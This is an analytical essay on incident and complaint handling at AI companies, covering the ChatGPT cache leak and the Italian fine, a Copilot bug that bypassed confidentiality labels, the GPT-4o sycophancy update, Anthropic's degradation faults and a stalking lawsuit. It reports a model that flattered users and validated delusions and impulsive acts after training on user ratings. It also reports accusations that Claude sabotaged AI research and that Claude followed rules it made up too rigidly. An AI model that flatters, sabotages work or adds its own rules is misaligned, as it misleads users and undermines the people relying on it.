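The fault was in ordinary software, not in the language model. ChatGPT's servers kept some user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they didn't have to search the main database for every request. OpenAI used Redis, a common caching system, and connected its servers to it through an open-source library, shared code that anyone can use and inspect.

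The library kept a pool of open connections and reused each one for many requests. Requests went into one queue and responses came out of another, and the library matched responses to requests only by their order. If OpenAI's server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed on the connection, and an unrelated request could collect it.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error. Occasionally it matched the type the server had requested, such as a list of chat titles, and the user saw someone else's data. The change at 1 a.m. caused a jump in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning bad data.

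OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check is probably the more valuable repair, because it should also stop faults with other causes from showing one user's data to another.

### How to establish the scope of a leak

When OpenAI shut ChatGPT down, it knew that a fault had exposed users' chat titles and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It later found that the same fault might also have exposed payment details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version: name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. The fault did not expose full card numbers.

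An investigator who looked only into the users' complaints would have missed the worse leak. It is safer to start from the broken component and list everything that passes through it. In this case that included subscribers' account management pages and subscription confirmation emails, some of which went to the wrong people. BestHub's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data*, a second-hand account, reports that several subscribers posted screenshots of strangers' email addresses on their own subscription pages. If that is right, some of the evidence of the worse leak was on Reddit and Twitter, not in the support queue. Taking ChatGPT offline also could not remove the misdirected emails from the inboxes they had already reached.

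A support agent who repeated the user's steps would almost certainly have seen only her own chats, because the leak required a request on a shared connection to be cancelled at a particular moment. To reproduce a leak of this kind, an engineer has to cancel large numbers of requests partway through on a test system and check whether any response reaches the wrong account. Once she can trigger the leak reliably, she can run the same test on the repaired version.

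OpenAI counted affected subscribers from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m., but payment details may have leaked earlier, because the change at 1 a.m. only made an existing fault more frequent. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility but had not confirmed any earlier leaks. If the change made cancellations 100 times as frequent, to use an invented figure, those nine hours would have produced as many leaks as 900 ordinary hours. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT Plus since 1 February, roughly 1,130 hours before the change, so more payment details would have leaked before the window than during it, assuming the faulty code was in use throughout and the number of subscribers stayed the same. If the change made cancellations 1,000 times as frequent, the window would account for almost nine-tenths of the leaks. OpenAI did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer.

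Counting the people affected means keeping several groups apart:

| Group | What OpenAI or the Italian authority disclosed |
|---|---|
| Users whose chat titles may have appeared to strangers | No number |
| Plus subscribers whose payment details may have appeared to strangers | 1.2% of those active in the nine hours; 440 people in Italy |
| Plus subscribers whose payment details a stranger actually saw | "Extremely low", in OpenAI's estimate |
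| Users who reported the fault to OpenAI | One at 7:50 a.m.; no total |

The 1.2% is an upper estimate for one kind of data within one window, not the share of all ChatGPT users who lost some privacy. OpenAI reached it by combining several data sources to identify the subscribers at risk. When logs cannot show which pages people viewed, it is sensible to include everyone whose data may have been exposed, because otherwise some people who need a warning would be left out. In any leak like this, the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of victims, because complaints come from people who received the data, and the people it belongs to have no way of knowing it was exposed.

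The two published accounts do not quite agree on whether strangers could read whole conversations, which is the most important question about a chatbot leak. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali wrote that some users' chats had been visible together with their registration details, which suggests that more than titles and first messages were exposed. It also attributed the error to the way OpenAI's systems queued prompts and answers. The authority may have been summarising loosely, since elsewhere in the same decision it refers to a bug in an open-source library.

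### Telling the wrong authority

OpenAI notified the Irish data protection authority on Thursday 23 March, and its report included the number of people at risk in each EU country. On Friday it published its account of the incident and emailed everyone whose payment details might have leaked. It sent nothing to the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

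On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. By then it also objected to the legal basis for training on personal data, the lack of information for the people concerned, false statements about individuals, and the absence of age checks. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, none of which concerned the leak. They included a clearer privacy notice, an age gate and an information campaign in the Italian media. Closing a leak quickly, as OpenAI did within hours, does not stop an authority from examining the rest of the product.

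The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not running the information campaign as ordered. The remaining €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for failing to report the leak.

OpenAI argued that it had notified the Irish authority in time and had assumed in good faith that the authority would pass the report on. It had chosen Ireland because it was about to open a subsidiary there, which it set up on 24 March, the day after the report. The Garante did not accept this defence. Under the EU's one-stop shop rule, a company with a base in the EU can deal with a single lead authority, usually the one in the country of its main office. OpenAI had no EU base on 20 March, so it should have notified the authority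 of every member state where the leak affected people, including Italy, where it affected 440.

OpenAI reasonably argues that Italy could have got all the facts from Dublin. But companies without an EU base would benefit greatly from choosing their own regulator, and a report to one authority does not guarantee quick action by the others. Ireland sent OpenAI a request for information on 13 April, two weeks after Italy blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI had already done the difficult part by working out within three days how many people were at risk in each country, so sending the same report to the other authorities would have taken little extra work.

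The quick repair helped reduce OpenAI's penalty. The Garante rated the violation as minor because few Italians were at risk, the data was of an ordinary kind, OpenAI had acted fast, and it had at least told some authority. None of this removed the duty to notify. Fixing the fault protects people from further exposure, but notification is still needed so that an authority can check the company's estimate of the damage and people whose details have already leaked know to distrust an email that quotes the last four digits of their card.

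When the Garante brought charges, it treated OpenAI's emails to users as an implied admission that the leak posed a high risk, because the GDPR requires such messages only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that it had rated the risk as low and emailed users voluntarily, and the Garante recorded that explanation in its final decision without disputing it. A company that warns people as a precaution should write down its risk assessment at the time, so that a regulator doesn't later take the warning as an admission of high risk. OpenAI also argued at its hearing that users had presumably come to no harm, since it had received no complaints or data rights requests between November 2022 and March 2023. It must have meant formal complaints, because the Garante's reconstruction of the incident includes a user's message at 7:50 a.m.

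### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it.

The dispute was about whether the Garante could still fine OpenAI after Ireland became the company's lead authority on 15 February 2024. That was three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges and almost nine months before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. It treated the missed notification as complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out, and sent only the continuing matters to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which said that a pending case moves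 to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Board had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court took this to mean that it can also arise with completed ones. The court added that judges would otherwise have to examine the nature of each violation before they knew who had the power to judge it.

The court decided the case on that ground and did not consider OpenAI's other nine, including the one on notification. *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, pointed out in June that the judges never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The judgment therefore does not establish that reporting to Ireland was enough. If anything, it supports the Garante on that point, because the court accepted that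 Italy had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, before Ireland took over. OpenAI had reported to Ireland before Ireland became its lead authority, and Italy was no longer competent when it imposed the fine. A company without an EU base should still plan to notify every national authority whose residents a leak affects.

### The assistant that summarised confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. An organisation can label a message confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from using material with that label. In early 2026, Microsoft had to deal with a code error that led Copilot to summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. This may not count as a leak, since no stranger saw anything.

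Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* says that Microsoft added the January date to its records later, and that it could instead be the day when an update broke the rule. Microsoft's log shows that the company identified the code error and began to deploy a patch within three hours of registering the problem. If customers did complain on 21 January, Microsoft took 13 days to accept the complaint. The patch then took more than two weeks to reach everyone.

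A fault like this generates few complaints because a good summary of one's own email looks like the product working properly. Anybody can see that a stranger's chat title is wrong, but only somebody who knows the organisation's policy will object to the summary. Tony Redmond, the Microsoft 365 specialist who leads the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, learned that the fault had affected his own organisation only from a reader's comment. Office365ITPros describes the test that followed, which used an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled confidential, and a question to Copilot about the project. Copilot's answer showed that a message existed but not what it said, because the patch had already arrived. An administrator who ran that test every week would probably have caught the fault in January, since sending the email puts a copy in Sent Items.

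Microsoft classified the problem as a "service degradation" and marked it as an advisory, a label that usually means limited scope or impact, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the fault affected. Its first alert told administrators that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which could mean either a poor summary or a failed security rule. Few people paid attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks later. By 18 February Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users.

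Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The user had written the emails, which were in the user's own mailbox, and the summary went to that same user. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach of this type requires unauthorised disclosure or access. If the only reader was the author, it is hard to see who received the data without authority.

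This may not cover every case. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent messages often include the thread beneath them, so Copilot presumably also read emails that other people had written. The organisation had also forbidden this use of the data, and an employee's permission to read an email does not allow an assistant to process it. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official view, treats the event as unauthorised access for roughly this reason.

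Microsoft's argument is stronger where only the person who wrote the email saw the summary. Using data against a customer's instructions may break a contract or another part of the GDPR, but that does not make it a disclosure. It becomes one if the summary reached someone who could not open the original, for example because an employee pasted it into a shared document without realising it drew on a confidential message. A law firm that promised a client to keep AI away from a case has a problem even if no summary was shared.

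The employer is usually the controller of its staff's email, so the employer, not Microsoft, has to judge whether there has been a breach. To do so, it needs to know which labelled emails Copilot summarised, for whom, and where the summaries went. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, but Microsoft did not answer and gave only the general statement about authorised access. A customer with a strict policy should have opened its own incident when it read the February alert, and asked Microsoft for the records before either company's logs expired.

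## Complaints that a model had got worse: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Many complaints to AI companies contain no evidence of a particular fault. Users write that a model has become lazy, forgetful or strange, often without giving an example. They have said this about almost every popular model, and companies have often disagreed. In 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

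In 2025, complaints that a model had got worse pointed to real faults at OpenAI and Anthropic. An April update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within five days. In August and September, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers, and Anthropic took about four weeks to open an incident.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about its absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

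According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday the 28th they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

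The tests before launch gave little warning. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group liked it and came back more often. But the A/B test relied on ratings and usage, and the model had been trained partly to maximise such ratings, so the test could hardly reveal that training had gone too far in pleasing people. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), although its own rules for the model discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

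OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model slightly "off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more pointed account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its good numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

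OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, hallucination and personality, can block a launch even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, consider an early trial for volunteers, and explain even small updates. Those explanations would also help complaint handlers, because users who know what changed can say whether their problem began with that change.

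The rollback removed only the worst of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. A company that rolls back because of complaints should test the older version for the same fault before it closes the incident.

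### Why flattery can be a safety problem

People ask chatbots whether to confront a relative, invest their savings or stop taking a medicine. A model that agrees too readily removes a check on bad plans. OpenAI wrote in its review that the April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

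Ordinary safety tests can miss flattery. The tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone asking for help with an attack. A user who is flattered means no harm, and the answer may contain nothing forbidden. For example, "I'm proud of you for trusting yourself" is harmless when said to someone who has just had a job interview, but dangerous when said to someone who has stopped taking an antipsychotic.

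Scale also matters. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode. If the update had pushed one in 100,000 of them towards a dangerous decision, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have affected 5,000 people. Nobody has published a real figure. The New York Times later found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these do not show how much harm this version did in a few days.

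### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to these faults:

| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic began releasing the fix | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
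| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September; to 28 August for Opus | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Not published |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The reports seemed to contradict each other because the faults affected different people. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so many customers there could truthfully say that nothing was wrong. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a follow-up request usually went to the same server as the one before it. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and each was routed independently, a user who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one being misrouted.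 If every user always stayed on one server, 0.8% of users would have all their requests misrouted and the rest would have none. The real routing was somewhere in between, and a few users got far worse service than their colleagues.

The compiler fault was even harder to diagnose. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely words. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those words, and under certain conditions the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

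Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were noisy. In a hypothetical test of 500 questions, of which a model normally answers 80% correctly, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points, while a fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers it by only about 0.6 points. Engineers would need roughly 30,000 questions to have a good chance of noticing that fault. A fault that ruined 16% of answers would be obvious, but only if the test ran on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on those servers.

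On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. Anthropic says it began investigating in late August. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, dates the formal incident to the first week of September.

### Reading users' conversations to find a fault

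Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers may read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Never relaxing these limits could leave a dangerous fault running, but relaxing them for every vague complaint would expose many people's private messages to find faults that mostly waste time.

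A company can avoid much of this conflict by separating the content of a conversation from the record of how its systems handled it. The record includes the time, model version, region and server, so staff can count complaints by server without reading any chats. OpenAI took this approach in October 2025, after complaints about its coding tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report for the Codex team, describes a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The team was soon triaging more than 100 reports a day. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse and traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug affecting less than 0.25% of sessions.

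Engineers still need the text of a conversation to reproduce most faults, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the user. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone asks the complainant to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send its identifier privately. The user can leave confidential material out of the new chat. For cases where someone may be in danger, the company needs a rule, written in advance, on who may open a conversation without permission, and a log of each time someone does.

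### The same problems in April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a second episode, this time in its coding tool, Claude Code. It too had three overlapping causes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the tool by default spent less effort on reasoning, because some users had found it slow.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in some long sessions kept deleting Claude's record of its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
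- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write shorter messages reduced the quality of its code.

Most of the lessons of 2025 applied again. The early reports again looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments hid the deletion bug. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the diagnosis possible.

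But two of the three causes were deliberate changes to the product. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible, since it had expected only a slight loss of quality in exchange for speed, but the distinction mattered little to a customer whose code got worse. Nine days before the review, Fortune (2026) reported complaints that the company had quietly reduced the default effort. A spokesperson pointed out that the public list of changes had included the reduction. Some users later told Fortune that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit". Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that the review came about seven weeks after the first change.

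### What turns dissatisfaction into an incident

Faults that produce error messages are easier to handle than those that only make users unhappy. On 27 November 2026 Anthropic announced elevated errors in its model Fable 5.2 and deployed a fix six minutes later, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). When complaints are the only symptom, triage staff need other evidence, and the cases suggest four kinds.

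A rise in complaints is meaningful only when compared with the usual rate for the same product and number of users. *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Detect Emerging Reliability Issues* (2016) describes a method from manufacturing that sorts complaints by topic and divides each count by the number of products in use. Without that division, a chatbot would seem to have developed a fault if its number of users doubled.

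Clustering can reveal a fault too small to stand out in the total. Suppose a company handles ten million requests a day and normally gets one complaint per 10,000, and misrouted requests draw complaints at five times that rate. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, daily complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,032, which is within ordinary variation. But the misrouted requests produce 40 complaints instead of the usual 8, and staff who sorted complaints by server type would have noticed on the first day. If 16% are misrouted, the total reaches 1,640 and the increase is obvious. These rates are invented, but complaints to Anthropic followed a similar course, with a problem hard to detect for most of August and unmistakable by the end of the month.

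Software can do the sorting. *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (2023) describes a case at a bank where staff searched for two hours for the cause of failing requests, gave up, and rolled back the whole system. An algorithm that compared combinations of attributes later pointed, in a few seconds, to one type of service that had just received a faulty update.

A reproducible example speeds up the response to a complaint. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes how he found a Codex fault that had shipped on 1 October and that OpenAI's 2025 search had missed. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. Good data can still come with a wrong explanation. TechRadar reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and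 found that signs of the tool giving up early or dodging work had risen from none to about ten a day. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one change she had cited hid Claude's reasoning without reducing it. Her team's problems could be real even if he was right about that change.

If complaints start soon after a change, the timing is only weak evidence that the change caused them, because a large company changes something almost every day. Engineers can test the link by undoing the change for a random group of users and seeing whether their complaints fall. Several changes may be responsible at once, as in both Anthropic episodes.

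A workable rule would be for an engineer to investigate any marked rise or cluster of complaints the same day, and to open an incident once someone can reproduce the fault or testing supports a link between the complaints and a change. OpenAI's flattery update would have met this rule by its first weekend, because complaints surged right after the release and anyone could reproduce the praise. At Anthropic, the jump in complaints on 29 August would have led an engineer to check that day's changes. Complaints about danger to a person should bypass the rule, because a single one may be enough to justify opening an incident.

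### Whether this would set off constant false alarms

People become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. That share also rose when the same voters judged the same pair again. Yet in 2024 the stronger model kept winning about as often as before, so voters had raised their standards without changing which model they preferred.

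If complaints drift in the same way, a company that compares this week with a fixed baseline from a year ago would see a gap of about 21 points and would always be on alert. If it compares this week with the previous four, the drift adds only about one point. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also show that subtracting the trend in other unchanged models removes most of the drift, but a complaint desk that did this would also hide any fault in servers that all the models share. Saved answers that people rate again from time to time would be a safer reference, since no server can alter them.

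Publicity also produces complaints. In a November 2026 poll by the technology site Android Authority, more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse, but Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* points out that the voters chose to take part and that nobody has confirmed a cause. Such a poll cannot show a rise without an earlier figure to compare with. A viral post can make complaints cluster by date or product, but it is much less likely to make them cluster by server, because users do not know which server answered them.

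Some accusations are partly right. The same month, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, and some offered Claude's confessions as proof. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, objected that a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whatever it did, according to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*. When Xinya Du corrected one experiment, the apparent effect shrank to a statistically insignificant 7%, Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) reports. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work, but said that Claude could follow rules it had made up during long tasks too rigidly, and that an early version of Fable 5 had given degraded answers about AI research. Triage staff should therefore have kept the complaints open without accepting the accusation of sabotage.

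The number of false alarms depends on how many combinations of product, region and server the company watches. If it checks 400 combinations each day, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, it gets four false alarms a day on average. Requiring a combination to cross the threshold two days running reduces that to about one false alarm every 25 days, provided the days are independent. The extra day's delay is acceptable for clumsy answers but too long for dangerous ones.

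The objection is therefore valid against a rule that requires a full incident or a rollback whenever complaints rise, but much weaker against one that takes an engineer a few hours to follow. Even the Codex investigation, which found no single large fault, found several small ones worth fixing.

### Why neither company had to tell an authority

No law required either company to file a report. Nobody's personal data had leaked, so the GDPR's breach rules did not apply. The AI Act's duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, more than three months after the flattery update and three days before Anthropic's first fault. Under those duties, a developer had to report only grave harm or a serious cybersecurity breach, and Anthropic disclosed neither. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not yet in force, and their thresholds are far higher.

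The result would probably be the same today, because OpenAI would have to report a death that its model's flattery led to, but not the update that made such a death more likely.

That seems right for Anthropic's faults, because a regulator could do little with a report that some answers had got worse. Anthropic's business customers needed the information more. A company using Claude to summarise medical notes would have wanted to know in August that some answers might contain errors, so that it could check them.

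The flattery update was a near miss at the least, and OpenAI should have had to send an authority a short confidential report. OpenAI published more within a week than such a report would contain, but its public review did not say that the restored version was sycophantic too, and an authority could have asked for test results on that version. The legal duty to report could apply when a company makes an emergency change to a widely used model because its behaviour might endanger users. "The model behaves badly" would be too vague a trigger. The duty would have to cover changes to the system prompt as well as rollbacks, or companies would have a reason to patch a dangerous model instead of withdrawing it.

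## Warnings to OpenAI about a stalker who used ChatGPT

People also complain about how someone else is using an AI product. The company then has to decide what to do about an account that the complainant does not own and cannot see.

On 13 November 2025 a San Francisco woman, who uses the pseudonym Jane Doe, wrote to OpenAI that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her. Eleven weeks earlier OpenAI had banned him over "Mass Casualty Weapons" and restored his account the next day. Doe sued in April 2026, alleging that OpenAI ignored her notice. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for a few weeks, without deciding whether her allegations are true.

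### What Doe alleges and what the emails show

According to the *Complaint* (2026) that Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, filed to open the case, the man is a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe, after months of using GPT-4o, that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a professional in July 2025, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He then had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment. One gave him 96% for integrity and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

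Doe has never had direct access to his chats, so her account relies on what he sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he blind-copied her. In *Declaration of Jane Doe*, Doe (2026) swore to the main events and attached many of those emails, which are better evidence than her lawyers' reading of them.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI bans the man and rejects his appeal | Shown by OpenAI's emails |
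| 29 August | OpenAI restores the account and apologises | Shown by OpenAI's email; that a human reviewer decided this is alleged |
| Following days | He sends OpenAI erratic emails, one with a link to a report on Doe | Emails shown; that they made the danger obvious is alleged |
| 13 November | Doe asks OpenAI to ban him and preserve his data | Shown by her email |
| 14 November | OpenAI calls her report "extremely serious and troubling" | Shown by OpenAI's email |
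| After 14 November | OpenAI does nothing and does not write again | Alleged |
| 30 December to 6 January 2026 | He threatens her by voicemail, text and an encoded message | Sworn by Doe; that ChatGPT encoded the message is alleged |
| January | Police arrest him; he faces four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon | Stated by her lawyers; the court later dismissed the charges |
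| April | OpenAI suspends his account | Admitted; when OpenAI first knew of the problem is disputed |

A court found the man unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility. On 8 April 2026 it released him because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Doe's lawyers told the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that he contacted her immediately and that she now has armed security, according to the blog's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026).

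One of the most damaging allegations, made by Edelson PC, is that the reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The evidence for that title is a screenshot the man sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration. The screenshot may show that he became more dangerous later, but it does not show what a reviewer could have seen in August. Doe did not notice the title when she received the screenshot, so she did not mention it in her notice.

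The reviewer may have been right that the man was not building a weapon. His emails list documents on "400 million in-utero asphyxiations per night", part of his theory that mothers with sleep apnea suffocate their unborn children. A filter for mass killing could plausibly have flagged these. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) offers a similar guess about another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation". If that is what happened, the reviewer correctly ruled out weapons but missed that the man was losing touch with reality and fixated on a woman he named. This is speculation, because OpenAI's email gave no reason for the reversal. A reviewer who clears an account of one kind of danger should always look for others before restoring it.

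### OpenAI's response and the court order

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply to Doe in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release. Edelson PC says OpenAI agreed on 9 April to suspend him, after the firm had announced that it would go to court.

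Doe's lawyers also wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to return, warn anyone else his chats identified as a target, alert the police and hand over the chats. OpenAI agreed only to the suspension and to steps against new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. It is unclear from public reporting whether the judge extended the suspension in May.

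At the April hearing, OpenAI argued that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate the right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy takes the concern seriously, partly because the man was not a party to the case and the judge did not hear from him. It also points out that OpenAI could have cut him off voluntarily without raising that problem. Free speech law therefore did not stop OpenAI from acting on Doe's notice in November.

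### Connecting the notice to the earlier ban

Doe gave OpenAI the man's name and email address, and forwarded an email he had sent the company that morning. A search for his address should have turned up the ban, the failed appeal, the reversal and his later emails, which included a link to a report with Doe's full name in its title. Whether anyone made that search is one of the main facts the lawsuit could reveal.

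Doe's notice on its own looked less urgent than the whole file. She described harassment, humiliation and worsening delusions. She did not mention weapons, a threat of violence or the August ban, although she had seen the emails about the ban. A triage agent who saw only her message might reasonably have put it in the same-day queue, but one who also saw the ban should have called a specialist at once.

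Even a reversed ban is useful evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50 users reported for harassment later threatens violence, and that an earlier weapons flag is ten times as common among those users as among the rest. Finding such a flag would raise the chance of a threat from 2% to about 17%. If reversed flags are only three times as common, the chance rises to about 6%, which still justifies an urgent look. The company can use this evidence only if it keeps the flag on record after the reversal, together with the reviewer's reason. Doe has asked the court to require that.

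The messages also seem to have stayed with customer service staff. In early September the man demanded a phone call about his account, called the problem "a matter of life or death" and said that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he could not read them. In its previous reply, OpenAI had asked him to check his login and send a screen recording. Doe addressed her notice to both the trust and safety team and support, and support answered. An agent who handles subscriptions cannot be expected to assess a stalker, but she should pass on any message in which someone reports fearing a named user, and the software should show her that user's earlier bans.

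### Checking the sender and judging the danger

OpenAI could have looked into Doe's report without first establishing who she was. She alleged a breach of its usage policies, which prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals, and OpenAI could confirm or refute that from its own records. Searching the man's account only for her name would have exposed less of his private life than reading all his chats. OpenAI still could not simply take her word, because a stalker could pose as the victim to get the real victim's account banned or to find out what she has told a chatbot.

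The sender's identity matters when the company is about to tell her something or act on facts that only she can supply. In this case, OpenAI could easily check it by comparing the email she forwarded with the copy in its own inbox. She had also copied an FBI address and a San Francisco police officer on her notice, and OpenAI could have reached the FBI and the officer through their switchboards.

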